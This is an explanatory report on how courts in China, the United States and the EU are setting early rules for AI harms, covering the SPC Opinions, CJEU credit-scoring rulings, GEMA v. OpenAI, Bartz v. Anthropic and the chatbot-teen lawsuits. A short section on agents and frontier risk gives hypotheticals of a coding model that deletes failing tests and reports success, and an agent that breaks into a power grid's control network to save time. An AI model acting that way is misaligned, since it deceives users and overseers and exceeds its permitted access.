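# Courts as Early Rule-Makers for AI Harms in China, the United States and the European Union

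## Why AI disputes reach courts before legislatures have acted

Courts in China, the United States and the European Union now settle many questions about who is responsible for harm from artificial intelligence (AI), mostly by applying law that is older than the technology. A legislature can leave such a question open for as long as its members disagree, but a judge must decide any dispute that is brought and that the court has power to hear, whether or not a statute mentions AI. Under Article 4 of the French Civil Code, a judge who refuses to rule because the law is silent can be prosecuted for denial of justice. Dismissing a case is also a decision, since it leaves the loss with the person who suffered it. Companies adjust their conduct in response to these decisions. A standard of conduct that they follow because of what courts have decided, or will probably decide, without any new statute,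 is a court-made rule.

Assunção (2025), in *Beyond Regulation*, collected 500 court and administrative decisions in which AI played a material part, from 39 countries and jurisdictions, and concluded that courts "are already regulating AI". The largest group, 92 cases, concerns the legal profession, including one about a Brazilian lawyer whose petition cited 43 precedents that a model had invented. Another 56 cases concern intellectual property, and 49 concern the use of AI by public authorities. The collection calls for some caution because none of these three largest groups consists of cases about people injured by AI products, and the count stops in early 2025.

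### The state of legislation in December 2026

China has no comprehensive AI law. On 3 November 2026, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) from the news outlet Caixin (财新网). The agency had made much the same promise in July, according to *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) from the technology site IT Home (IT之家). University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* lists rules that already apply to Chinese AI companies: departmental measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI, a labelling duty from September 2025, and an amended Cybersecurity Law that brought AI into national legislation for the first time on 1 January 2026. These rules mainly cover what providers must file, label and assess. Judges deciding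 who compensates an injured user have the SPC Opinions, 24 provisions of guidance on AI disputes that the Supreme People's Court released on 7 September 2026.

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI harms. *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, May 2026) notes that Congress "has yet to act". State legislators have been more active. *AI Regulation Report* (Chelle and Ahmad, 2026) counts 1,080 AI bills across the country in 2025, most of which did not become law. Some that did are substantial, such as California's SB 53, which gives developers of large models duties to reduce risk. Whether federal law will displace such state rules (pre-emption) remains in dispute. For now, people injured by an AI product will usually sue under state tort and consumer law.

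The EU has legislated the most but still leaves much of AI liability to older law. The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, put forward an AI Liability Directive in September 2022, listed it for withdrawal in February 2025, and published the formal notice of withdrawal on 6 October 2025. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) gives the official reason as no foreseeable agreement. The AI Act, a general statute that sorts AI systems by risk, passed in 2024, but the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems through an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the regulation moved the date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already fall under EU safety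 law, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

Late technical standards explain much of the delay. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that the standards bodies missed a deadline in April 2025 and another that August. The first standard, on quality management, came out only in October 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave Brussels more time. Other parts of the Act do apply. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine banned practices, including harmful manipulation and social scoring; eight of the bans date from February 2025 and the ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, from this December.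 The postponement also affects court cases, because in many legal systems a breach of a statutory safety duty helps to show that a company was careless, and claimants cannot point to a breach of the high-risk duties until December 2027.

### Torts, fault and strict liability

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. For example, a driver who looks at a phone and knocks down a cyclist commits a tort, even though the two have no contract. The cyclist can sue for compensation, and the state may separately prosecute the driver for a crime. The usual term in EU documents is "non-contractual liability", which means roughly the same thing.

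Fault liability requires a claimant to show that the defendant failed to take proper care or meant the harm, while strict liability does not require proof of a lack of care. Suppose a health chatbot recommends a dangerous dose and a patient takes it. Under fault liability, the patient has to show what the company did wrong, for instance that it skipped tests a careful developer would have run. Strict liability for products is much easier for claimants, because the company can lose even if it tested for years. But the patient must still prove that the product had a defect, meaning a flaw in its design, making or warnings that made it less safe than the law requires, and that the defect caused the injury.

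The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products regardless of fault, and it covers AI and other software, according to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* notes that it applies only to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so a chatbot released earlier stays under the old rules. Claims under contract or national fault law also remain available, according to the directive's recitals (European Union, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024).

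The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have changed the rules for fault-based claims. A patient who sues over the chatbot's advice needs records that would show carelessness, but the company holds them. Even with the records, it may be hard to trace a particular answer to a particular lapse. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes two remedies in the proposal. National courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems suspected of causing damage. Under certain conditions, they would also have applied a "presumption of causality", accepting that the company's fault led to the system's output unless the company disproved it. The draft did not include strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, which Parliament had asked for in 2020.

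Even this milder version had little support. Parliament's internal market committee called it premature and unnecessary in May 2025. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the Commission announced its retreat just after a Paris summit where US Vice President JD Vance had attacked European regulation, but adds that the proposal's future already "did not look so bright" before the summit. European claimants who rely on fault must still prove the causal link under their own country's rules.

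Claimants can also sue under consumer protection law, which forbids unfair or misleading commercial practices. The dispute is then about what a company promised its customers, what it left out and how it designed the sale. A company that advertises a chatbot as safe for children when its own tests show otherwise may break such a law before any child is harmed. This makes consumer law useful to public authorities, which can often bring a case without an individual victim.

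### Who can sue, and what a court can order

The claimant is usually the injured person, or the family after a death. When many people have the same complaint, US courts may let a few of them sue for the whole group in a class action, which makes small individual losses worth a lawyer's time. A US state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can sue under consumer law or over a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. In the EU, approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of consumers.

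China gives a large part of this work to prosecutors, who can bring civil and administrative cases in the public interest as well as criminal ones. Xinhua's *China mulls refining scope, procedures for procuratorial public-interest litigation* (2026) traces the practice from a pilot in 2015 to nationwide use in 2017, and describes its expansion from pollution and food safety to child protection, data privacy and telecom fraud. Prosecutors handled more than 1.22 million such cases between July 2015 and September 2025. Many of these cases were not lawsuits, because prosecutors try to fix a problem by sending formal suggestions to government bodies before they go to court. They sent more than 868,000 of these suggestions over the same period.

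China adopted a dedicated statute on public-interest suits by prosecutors on 6 November 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China adopts law on procuratorial public-interest litigation, effective 2027*, 2026). 刘 and 孙's Xinhua report, *公益司法保护迎来专门法 守护你我利益* (2026), adds that civil suits can now also target monopolistic conduct and violations of many workers' rights, and that prosecutors may support suits by other authorised bodies. Neither account lists AI as a separate category, so a prosecutor would presumably bring an AI case under another one, such as data privacy or child protection.

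The remedy depends on the claim. Damages are money for the loss and, in some US cases, a further sum to punish the defendant. An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and it can require changes to a product. For example, a judge might order a company to add an age check or stop selling a feature. Governments can often ask for civil penalties, and Chinese courts can order an apology. All of these orders bind only the parties to the case. A rival company whose product has the same flaw does not have to comply, though it risks being sued too.

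### The path of a lawsuit

The steps below follow US practice, where most of the injury suits discussed here arise.

1. The complaint. The plaintiff, as the person suing is known there, files a document with the alleged facts and the legal claims. A complaint proves nothing. The other side has not answered it, and no judge has tested a word of it.
2. The motion to dismiss. The defendant asks the judge to end the case at once. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the law would then give the plaintiff a claim. If the answer is yes, the case goes on, and the facts are as unproven as before.
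3. Evidence. In discovery each side can compel the other to hand over evidence, which in an AI case may mean chat logs, test results and internal messages. Afterwards either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, on the ground that no factual dispute worth a trial remains.
4. Trial. A jury, or a judge sitting alone, hears the evidence and makes findings on the disputed facts.
5. Appeal. A higher court checks whether the trial court applied the law correctly and seldom reopens the facts. Its reading of the law binds the courts below it.

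European and Chinese courts follow a broadly similar order, but their judges direct more of the evidence-gathering, and neither system has discovery as broad as that in the US. This is why the disclosure power in the AI Liability Directive mattered.

The parties can settle a case at any of the five steps, usually for money, without the court ruling on who was right. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, alleged that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm without adequate safeguards. In 2025 a federal court in Florida dismissed part of the case but let the claims of negligence and failure to warn proceed. The parties then agreed to settle, though Chelle and Ahmad noted in April 2026 that the deal was not yet final. No court has found that the chatbot caused the death. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT, the court did rule.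 The Georgia court granted OpenAI summary judgment in 2025, holding among other things that the company had not been negligent, and later defendants can cite that ruling.

Commentators sometimes treat a settlement as if it were a court ruling. Jamison and Chelle find a "clear" message that employers remain responsible in *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, a federal agency's suit over hiring software that screened out older applicants. They may well be right about the law, but the case settled, so it is weak evidence of what a judge would have held. They are more convincing when they argue that making rules through lawsuits is slow and expensive and leaves businesses with a patchwork of precedents.

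### AI agents, model deception and frontier risk

The procedure above works best for people who know they were hurt and who hurt them. Newer AI systems can behave in ways that suit this procedure less well.

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions in computer systems, with little or no step-by-step instruction. For example, if someone asks an agent to book a cheap flight to Lisbon, it searches for flights, chooses one and pays with their card. If it buys a non-refundable ticket for the wrong month, a court must first decide whose act the purchase was, a step lawyers call attribution.

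Model deception occurs when a model hides its actions from, or misreports them to, its developer, its user or a monitoring system. For example, a coding model that cannot get a program to pass its tests might delete the failing tests and report that everything works. A customer who believes the report knows of nothing to allege in a complaint, but must file one before discovery could reveal the model's logs.

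Frontier risk is the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable AI systems, including model deception and agents acting outside their instructions. An agent assigned to repair a power company's billing software might, for example, break into the control network to save time and cut off a region's electricity. Many people could sue after the blackout, but most tort law would not let anyone sue beforehand, because the danger would not yet have injured anyone.

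## When a court decision becomes a rule of conduct

Most court decisions matter only to the parties. To count as a court-made rule for AI companies, a decision must have reach, clarity and effect. It has reach if companies outside the case have reason to expect later judges to treat them the same way. It has clarity if a company's lawyer can turn it into an instruction to engineers, such as to block a false statement once the victim complains. It has effect if companies then change what they do because of the courts, rather than because of a new statute, bad press or existing plans.

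Anyone can check reach and clarity by reading legal documents. Effect requires evidence about companies' behaviour and motives, which is much harder to get.

### Four kinds of Chinese court guidance

China's Supreme People's Court (SPC) closed 31,958 cases in 2025, while courts across the country closed about 36.2 million, according to the SPC's *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), its annual report to the legislature. The SPC cannot correct lower courts one appeal at a time, so it issues guidance to them. The four main forms of guidance are listed below, from most to least binding.

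1. Judicial interpretation. This is a formal statement by the SPC of how courts must apply a law. China Justice Observer's *Knowing Judicial Interpretation in China* (2020) explains that it binds every court, and that a judge who relies on one must name it in the judgment. The SPC files each interpretation with the legislature's standing committee within 30 days. How far interpretations bind anyone outside the courts is unclear, as Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Remarks on the Amended Arbitration Law* points out.
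2. Guiding case. Here the SPC selects a past judgment as a model, a power that it has by statute. A judge with a similar case "should refer to" it, according to Library of Congress' *Supreme People's Court Issues Guidance on Similar-Case Searches* (2020). If a party raises a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court referred to it and why. The judge can quote it as a supporting reason but not as the legal basis of the decision. The SPC's Yang Wanming put its status neatly: Yang (2021), in *Yang Wanming's speech at the Fourth China-Singapore Legal and Judicial Roundtable*, describes guiding cases as binding in fact, though not a formal source of law.
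3. Judicial policy document. Most of these have the title "opinions" (意见). They direct the lower courts but lack the force of law, and judges cannot cite them in judgments. Judges do cite them in the trial reports they write on a case, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The "Soft Law" of the Supreme People's Court*.
4. Typical case. A court publishes a judgment as an example, and other judges may consider it or ignore it. No statute provides for the practice, as China Justice Observer's *What Do SPC's Typical Cases Do?* (2021) notes. Nor do only courts publish them. A Beijing city office put out 46 in *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection on technology law that mixes judgments with the work of prosecutors, regulators and law firms.

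The lower three forms are closer to each other in practice than this order suggests. The 2020 instruction for judges to look up guiding cases is itself a set of "opinions", and courts are expected to obey it. China Justice Observer doubts that even guiding cases have worked as intended, because Chinese judges are used to working from statutes.

The SPC also makes heavy use of typical cases, the weakest form. In November and December 2025 it issued or helped issue close to two dozen groups of them, according to Supreme People's Court Monitor's *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*. Its president, Zhang Jun, prefers to convey policy this way because interpretations take longer to write. In February 2026 the SPC published five guiding cases on road crime, which make clear that a driver stays fully responsible after switching on assisted driving, according to China Daily (2026).

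### The status and origin of the SPC Opinions

The SPC Opinions are a judicial policy document and create no new law. A judge who follows them must still base the judgment on the Civil Code or another statute. But the statutes are vague enough on AI that the SPC's reading of them will probably settle many cases. Zhao, a partner at the law firm Rimon, credits the Opinions with "significant practical authority" in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

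Susan Finder, a lawyer who has followed the SPC for three decades, gives the best account of their origin in *Supreme People's Court's AI Policy Document*, published by Supreme People's Court Monitor. The SPC set up a drafting group under its Research Office in 2025, and its intellectual property division contributed heavily. The group studied questions from judges, existing judgments and foreign law. It then consulted lower courts, government bodies, industry and selected scholars, but not the public. The SPC's judicial committee approved the draft in principle and apparently asked for additions on the rights of the dead and on crime. Finder thinks the SPC chose not to issue a judicial interpretation because interpretations are slow to draft and meant to last. She also guesses that it timed the release for Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, though no official source confirms this.

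Guangdong's High People's Court did not wait for national guidance. In April 2025 it issued its own policy on AI and intellectual property, the first in the country according to Zheng and Li's *Guangdong first to issue judicial policy on IP disputes* (2025). Zhao notes that Chinese courts had sometimes reached different outcomes in AI disputes, and national guidance is supposed to reduce this. The SPC still wants room to adjust, and in March 2026 its senior intellectual property judge, Li Jian, promised to draw rules from individual rulings, according to MLex's *China's top court drafts AI guidance, signals case-by-case approach to disputes* (2026).

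### What the 24 provisions cover

The SPC's announcement divides the text into five parts. Provisions 1 and 2 set out political guidance and general principles. Provisions 3 to 11 deal with torts, for which liability depends on fault unless a statute provides otherwise. They cover cloned faces and voices, digital copies of the dead, the use of AI to uncover private details, training on personal data, defective AI products and accidents involving self-driving cars. Provisions 12 to 16 deal with intellectual property. The rest deal with evidence, crime and cooperation between courts and other authorities.

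Several provisions are clear enough for a company to act on. Under provision 7, a person whom a chatbot defames can send the provider a notice with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. If the provider does not promptly take steps such as stopping the model from generating the content, it becomes liable for the resulting harm. A user who deliberately provoked the output is also liable, and the provider may have to block the prompts that produced it. The SPC adapted this approach from the Civil Code's rule for online platforms. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) reports that Si Yanli, deputy head of the SPC's Research Office, argued that providers cannot foresee what users will type or review every answer. The comparison with platforms is limited because a platform can delete a post, whereas a model may repeat the same falsehood in different words.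 Provision 7 does not specify how quickly a provider must act to count as "prompt" or how reliable the fix must be.

Provision 8 adds a faster remedy, the injunction. China Youth Daily's *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* (2026) explains that a victim of a fake sexual video, for example, can ask for one before the damage spreads, and that the court can direct it at the AI provider as well as the user. Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026) reports that businesses can be liable if their algorithms charge consumers different prices for the same goods without good reason. Consumers can also claim punitive damages if a seller uses a fake celebrity to defraud them.

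The rules on evidence may change company practice more than anything above. A copyright owner who sues has to show that the AI system generated the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence on where its training data came from, how it trained the model and how the model works. Li Jian's reason was that outsiders cannot get this evidence, according to *最高法发布重要《意见》：对这两个问题暂不作规定* (2026), a report on the press conference. A developer without training records will therefore struggle to defend itself. A court can excuse open-source developers who provide code modules for free and publicly explain the modules' functions and safety risks.

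### Two copyright questions left open

The SPC deliberately left out two questions its drafters could not agree on: whether AI-generated content can have copyright, and whether developers may train models on copyrighted works without permission. The drafters set out the arguments in a commentary published the same day, which *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解* (安, 2026) summarises.

Chinese law requires a work to be created by a human, original and expressed in some form. The drafters found wide disagreement about whether a person who types prompts meets these conditions. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), courts were fairly generous to users in 2023 and 2024 and then grew stricter. A British statute of 1988 has a provision on computer-generated works, so the commentary's claim that no country has yet legislated on the issue is not quite right.

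Some drafters compared training to human learning. They argued that it does not normally reproduce the works or interfere with their sale, and that a developer could not realistically negotiate with millions of scattered owners. Others replied that models sometimes do reproduce their training material or generate content that competes with it. They also thought that commercial and non-commercial training might deserve different treatment, and that training fits none of the exceptions listed in Chinese copyright law. The second group has the stronger argument under the current statute, but the first group raises a practical problem that only a licensing scheme or a new exception would solve. The Supreme People's Court has given companies that train models in China no instruction on either question.

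### The Beijing Internet Court's typical cases

On 10 September 2025, a year before the SPC Opinions, the Beijing Internet Court published eight typical cases on AI. National Law Review cautions that cases from this court may have limited authority unless the SPC has also designated them as typical, which it had done for two of the eight.

One of those two cases concerned Yin, a voice actor who found an AI copy of their voice on sale in a text-to-speech product. A media company had hired Yin to make recordings and then passed them to a software company, which trained the product on them. In April 2024 the court held that a person's right in their voice extends to an AI copy that listeners can recognise. It also held that owning the copyright in a recording did not give the media company permission to clone the speaker's voice. The court ordered the two companies to pay 250,000 yuan. Provision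 4 of the SPC Opinions now extends much the same protection nationwide.

In another case, a platform's detection software flagged a user's post as unlabelled AI content, and the platform hid the post and briefly suspended the account. The user, Tang, insisted the post was their own writing. The court accepted that platforms may use such software, but found that this platform had not given adequate explanation or evidence for its decision and ordered it to reverse the penalty. The lesson for other platforms is fairly clear, but their legal duty to follow it is weak.

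It is hard to tell whether any of this guidance has an effect, partly because the SPC Opinions are only three months old. Zhao expects them to matter to companies well before a dispute reaches court, because records and complaint procedures may later affect liability. That is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that companies have changed anything. Administrative rules in China already gave providers duties on labelling and content before the SPC acted, so a company that improves its complaint system this winter may be responding to a regulator rather than to the Opinions.

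### How the EU's Court of Justice answers national courts

Most disputes under EU law start and end in national courts. When a national judge is unsure what an EU statute means, Article 267 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the judge suspend the case and send questions to the Court of Justice. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal must normally do so. The Court of Justice interprets the law and leaves the facts and the outcome to the national judge. Its interpretation binds the court that asked and, in practice, courts in all 27 member states. An answer often takes well over a year.

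The SCHUFA case (C-634/21) began when a lender refused a woman a loan. She asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had calculated her score, a prediction of whether she would repay. SCHUFA gave only a general outline, citing trade secrets. She took the matter to the data protection authority and then to an administrative court in Wiesbaden.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that seriously affect a person. SCHUFA, which calculated the credit score, argued that the lender made the decision. This left a gap, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA would then need a ground that the GDPR accepts, such as explicit consent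 or authorisation by national law, and the person would have safeguards such as human review. The ruling applies well beyond credit. For example, a company that sells automated rankings of job applicants could fall under the same rule if employers mostly follow the ranking. The Court did not specify how heavily a customer must rely on a score before the reliance counts as strong.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) dealt with what a company must explain about an automated credit check. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after such a check. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had run the check, for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the GDPR requires. On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the company must describe, in concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied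 to the customer's data. Telling the customer how the result would have changed with different data might be enough, but handing over a formula would not. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

A company that uses a simple scoring formula can follow this ruling almost as a specification. Developers of large neural networks will find it harder to follow, since they may not know which principles their system "actually applied". They can still vary the inputs and report how the output changes, which is similar to what the Court suggested.

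SCHUFA has since announced a simpler score, based on twelve criteria, that consumers can look up and recalculate. The ruling probably helped, but SCHUFA had already launched a transparency campaign, so the new score is only partial evidence that the ruling changed its conduct.

### GEMA v. OpenAI

A German court has addressed part of the question that the SPC left open. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over nine well-known German songs whose lyrics ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. On 11 November 2025 the Regional Court in Munich ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that lyrics fixed in a model's parameters are legally a copy, even though they are stored only as numbers. It also held that the EU's exception for text and data mining, which permits copying for automated analysis, did not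 cover such copies. The court found OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rejecting the argument that the users who prompted it were to blame.

The judgment gives developers a clear rule. To be safe in Munich, a developer must license the lyrics or prevent its models from memorising them, because a filter on the answers would leave the copy inside the model. But the judgment's reach is limited. It was not final when issued, and OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. A further appeal on points of law could take the case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. Other German courts do not have to follow the regional court. A week earlier, the High Court in London took a very different view of a model's parameters in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, holding that an image model that stores no copies of its training pictures is not itself an infringing copy. Within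 the EU, only the Court of Justice can settle the point, and a Hungarian court sent it questions about copyright and Google's chatbot in 2025 (*Like Company v. Google*, C-250/25).

### Four American outcomes and their force

US law gives appeals court judgments the most force. A federal appeals court's reading of the law binds the trial courts in its region, and a state's highest court binds all courts in that state on state law. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright registration. The defendant was the head of the US Copyright Office, which registers works nationwide, so the ruling mattered far outside Washington.

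A trial judge's ruling binds only the parties. Other judges may find the reasoning persuasive, but even the same judge is free to decide differently in the next case. Such rulings still matter in a field with few appeal judgments, because lawyers have little else to cite.

A jury verdict has even less legal reach, since jurors decide the facts of one case and normally give no reasons. Companies can learn from it what a jury may believe and how much it may award. Zhao reports that in March 2026 a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user. The case was a test trial from a large group of similar suits, meant to help both sides estimate what the others are worth, though the next jury can still disagree.

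A settlement is a contract. It sets no precedent, and the defendant usually admits nothing. In a class action, the judge has to approve the terms, but decides only whether they are fair to the class.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest AI settlement so far shows why a court decision's formal legal rank is a poor guide to its practical influence. In August 2024, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in federal court in San Francisco. Anthropic had bought printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It had also downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate libraries.

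On 23 June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training Anthropic's models on the authors' books was fair use, the US exception that permits some copying without a licence. He held that scanning books Anthropic had bought was also fair use, but that downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not, and he ordered a trial over the pirated copies. In July he allowed the authors to represent a class of copyright owners.

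This changed the sums at stake. US law lets a copyright owner claim damages without proving any loss, normally at least $750 per work and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 480,000 works that the settlement eventually covered, damages could range from about $360 million to $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per work, and to destroy the pirated files. The judge gave preliminary approval on 25 September. The authors gave up only claims over past conduct and kept any claims over what the models generate.

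Anthropic won the only ruling in the case on training itself, so the $1.5 billion should not be treated as the price of training on books. Two days after that ruling, another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, wrote in *Kadrey v. Meta* that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because the output could flood the market for the originals. He still ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of such harm. The two trial court rulings give companies conflicting guidance on whether training is legal, and copyright suits are slow to reach the appeals courts that could resolve the conflict.

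The message on piracy is much clearer: developers should not build libraries from pirate sites, and they should keep receipts for the books they buy. This matters in practice to other developers too, because any that used the same sites are subject to the same statute and could face a similar class action. News of the settlement travelled quickly, and the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree listed it in its AI digest for that month, *人工智能月刊* (2025).

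The evidence of an effect on conduct is less clear. According to Alsup's order, Anthropic hired a former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project in February 2024 to obtain books on a large scale, six months before the authors sued. The settlement cannot have caused that change. Fear of a future ruling may have, and that would be enough to count as the effect of a court-made rule. Few other developers disclose where their books come from, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have stopped using pirated ones.

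### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed after lawsuits

The suits over chatbots and teenagers offer better evidence, because the companies announced their changes. Character.AI runs a service where users talk to invented characters. The parents in these cases allege that chatbots harmed their children, but no court has found that they did.

| Date | Lawsuit | Company's step |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Megan Garcia sues Character.AI in Florida over her son's suicide | Same day: Character.AI announces changes to its models for minors and a reminder after an hour of use |
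| 9 December 2024 | Two families sue Character.AI in Texas | 12 December: it announces a separate model for teenagers and promises parental controls |
| 25 March 2025 | Both suits continue | Character.AI starts offering parents a weekly activity report |
| 26 August 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine sue OpenAI in California over his suicide | Same day: OpenAI says that parental controls are coming |
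| 29 September 2025 | The Raine suit continues | OpenAI launches parental controls |
| 29 October 2025 | More families have sued Character.AI in September | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November |

The protections Character.AI announced in late 2024 are the strongest evidence that lawsuits change conduct. Twice within two months, the company announced new protections within three days of being sued. No statute on companion chatbots was close to passing at the time; California's SB 243, the first important one, did not reach the state senate until January 2025. Character.AI had probably been working on some of the protections already, since one of them, a separate model, would take more than three days to build. When Garcia sued, the company also described a pop-up with a suicide-prevention hotline as recently added. The suits may therefore have affected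 the timing of the announcements more than their content. Character.AI made these changes long before any judge had ruled, so it was responding to the risk of losing and to the publicity around the complaints.

By autumn 2025 the causes are much harder to separate. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI and OpenAI, to answer questions about companion chatbots. Parents testified in the Senate five days later. California's governor signed SB 243 on 13 October, and on 28 October two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Character.AI announced its own ban the next day, citing news reports and questions from regulators among its reasons. SB 243 cannot explain the ban by itself, because it lets minors keep chatting and requires measures such as break reminders and a procedure for suicidal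 users. The threat of a stricter federal law or the growing number of lawsuits might explain it.

OpenAI's controls let a parent set quiet hours, turn off features such as voice and memory, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. They work only if the parent and the teenager link their accounts. OpenAI had started adding reminders to take breaks in early August, before the Raines sued, and 44 attorneys general had warned AI companies about harm to children on 25 August. Still, OpenAI promised parental controls on the day of the suit and delivered them within five weeks, before SB 243 became law. The lawsuit and the press coverage of it came at the same time, and the public record does not show how much each influenced OpenAI.

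In the same weeks, a leaked document rather than an injury suit prompted Meta to change its chatbots, which suggests that publicity can be enough to make a company act. On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and a senator opened an inquiry. By the end of the month, Meta said it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers.

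## Fault and the care an AI company must take

Character.AI and OpenAI added safeguards before any judge had told them how much care the law requires. In most AI disputes, liability depends on fault. Few AI companies intend to injure their users, so lawyers mostly argue about negligence, or carelessness.

### What a claimant has to prove

A US plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove four elements:

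1. Duty. The defendant had a legal obligation to take care to protect people in the plaintiff's position.
2. Breach. The defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have taken.
3. Cause. The plaintiff would not have suffered the harm without the breach, and harm of that general kind was foreseeable.
4. Damage. The plaintiff suffered a loss that the law compensates.

A company that offers a health chatbot owes a duty of care to the patients it invites to rely on it, and skipping the usual tests would breach that duty. If the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose, an injured patient must also show that the tests would have caught the error and that the dose caused the injury. If a pharmacist spots the mistake and nobody takes the dose, the company may have been reckless, but it is not liable to the patient in negligence.

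Under Article 1165(1) of China's Civil Code, anyone who through fault infringes another person's civil rights or interests and causes damage is liable. Judges look for an infringing act, fault, damage and a causal link, and they usually consider the duty of care when deciding fault.

### Ordinary fault as China's default rule

Zhao explains that the Civil Code has three bases for liability, which are ordinary fault, strict liability and, between them, presumed fault, where the defendant has to prove that it was careful. Provision 3 of the SPC Opinions makes ordinary fault the default for AI, and judges may apply presumed fault or strict liability only where a statute clearly provides for it.

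Article 69 of the Personal Information Protection Law presumes fault, so a developer accused of misusing people's data in training may have to prove that it took care. Self-driving cars and other physical AI products come under product liability. Sun Haoliang (2026), in *规则转译*, says generative AI is treated differently because it mainly produces information, while a car can injure people directly. Sun writes that the higher risk of medical or financial AI raises the level of care required but does not remove the need to prove fault. The distinction between physical harm and information is not always clear, because a patient who follows bad advice about a dose can be physically injured.

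The SPC's stated reason was to avoid heavy liability that could discourage innovation while the industry is young. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute on AI and law at Tsinghua University, made the same argument in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), saying that a company without fault pays nothing, so the fear of constant blame will not stifle its work. There was also a legal reason, since the Civil Code allows strict liability only where a statute provides for it. The SPC could not have imposed it on chatbots by policy document alone, but it could have chosen to try to classify them as products.

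Earlier judgments had treated fault differently. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares two copyright cases about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. In the Guangzhou case, a website's image generator produced pictures close to the original character. The court found infringement from the similarity alone and considered the company's fault only when it set the damages. In the Hangzhou case, users had uploaded Ultraman pictures to a platform and trained small add-on models on them. To decide whether the platform was at fault, the court considered how famous the character was, how obvious the infringement was, how the platform made money and whether it had taken reasonable preventive steps.

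Both companies lost, but only the Hangzhou approach lets a company avoid liability by being careful. The SPC has since taken a similar position. Li Jian, its senior intellectual property judge, told reporters that liability for infringing output should match a company's control and duty of care, according to China Youth Daily. Judges are to consider, among other things, who supplied the training data and who profited.

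### The factors a Chinese judge weighs

Provision 3 also lists factors for deciding whether someone was at fault, and how seriously. A judge must consider the setting in which people use the system, how autonomous it is, the transparency of the technology and of the information about it, the potential risk, and how far the harm could spread. The judge must also consider what developers and providers did to prevent harm and what was technically possible. For users, the judge considers how well they could foresee and control the damage.

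Zhao's English summary applies the factor of foresight and control to all "the parties", but the Chinese text applies it to users who infringe someone's rights with AI. Developers often argue that they could not have foreseen a particular output. The Chinese text therefore gives them no express defence on that ground, but its list of factors is open-ended, so a judge may still consider the argument. Under Provision 2, judges should also distinguish general-purpose from specialised models, and open from closed ones, partly because developers can control some kinds more than others.

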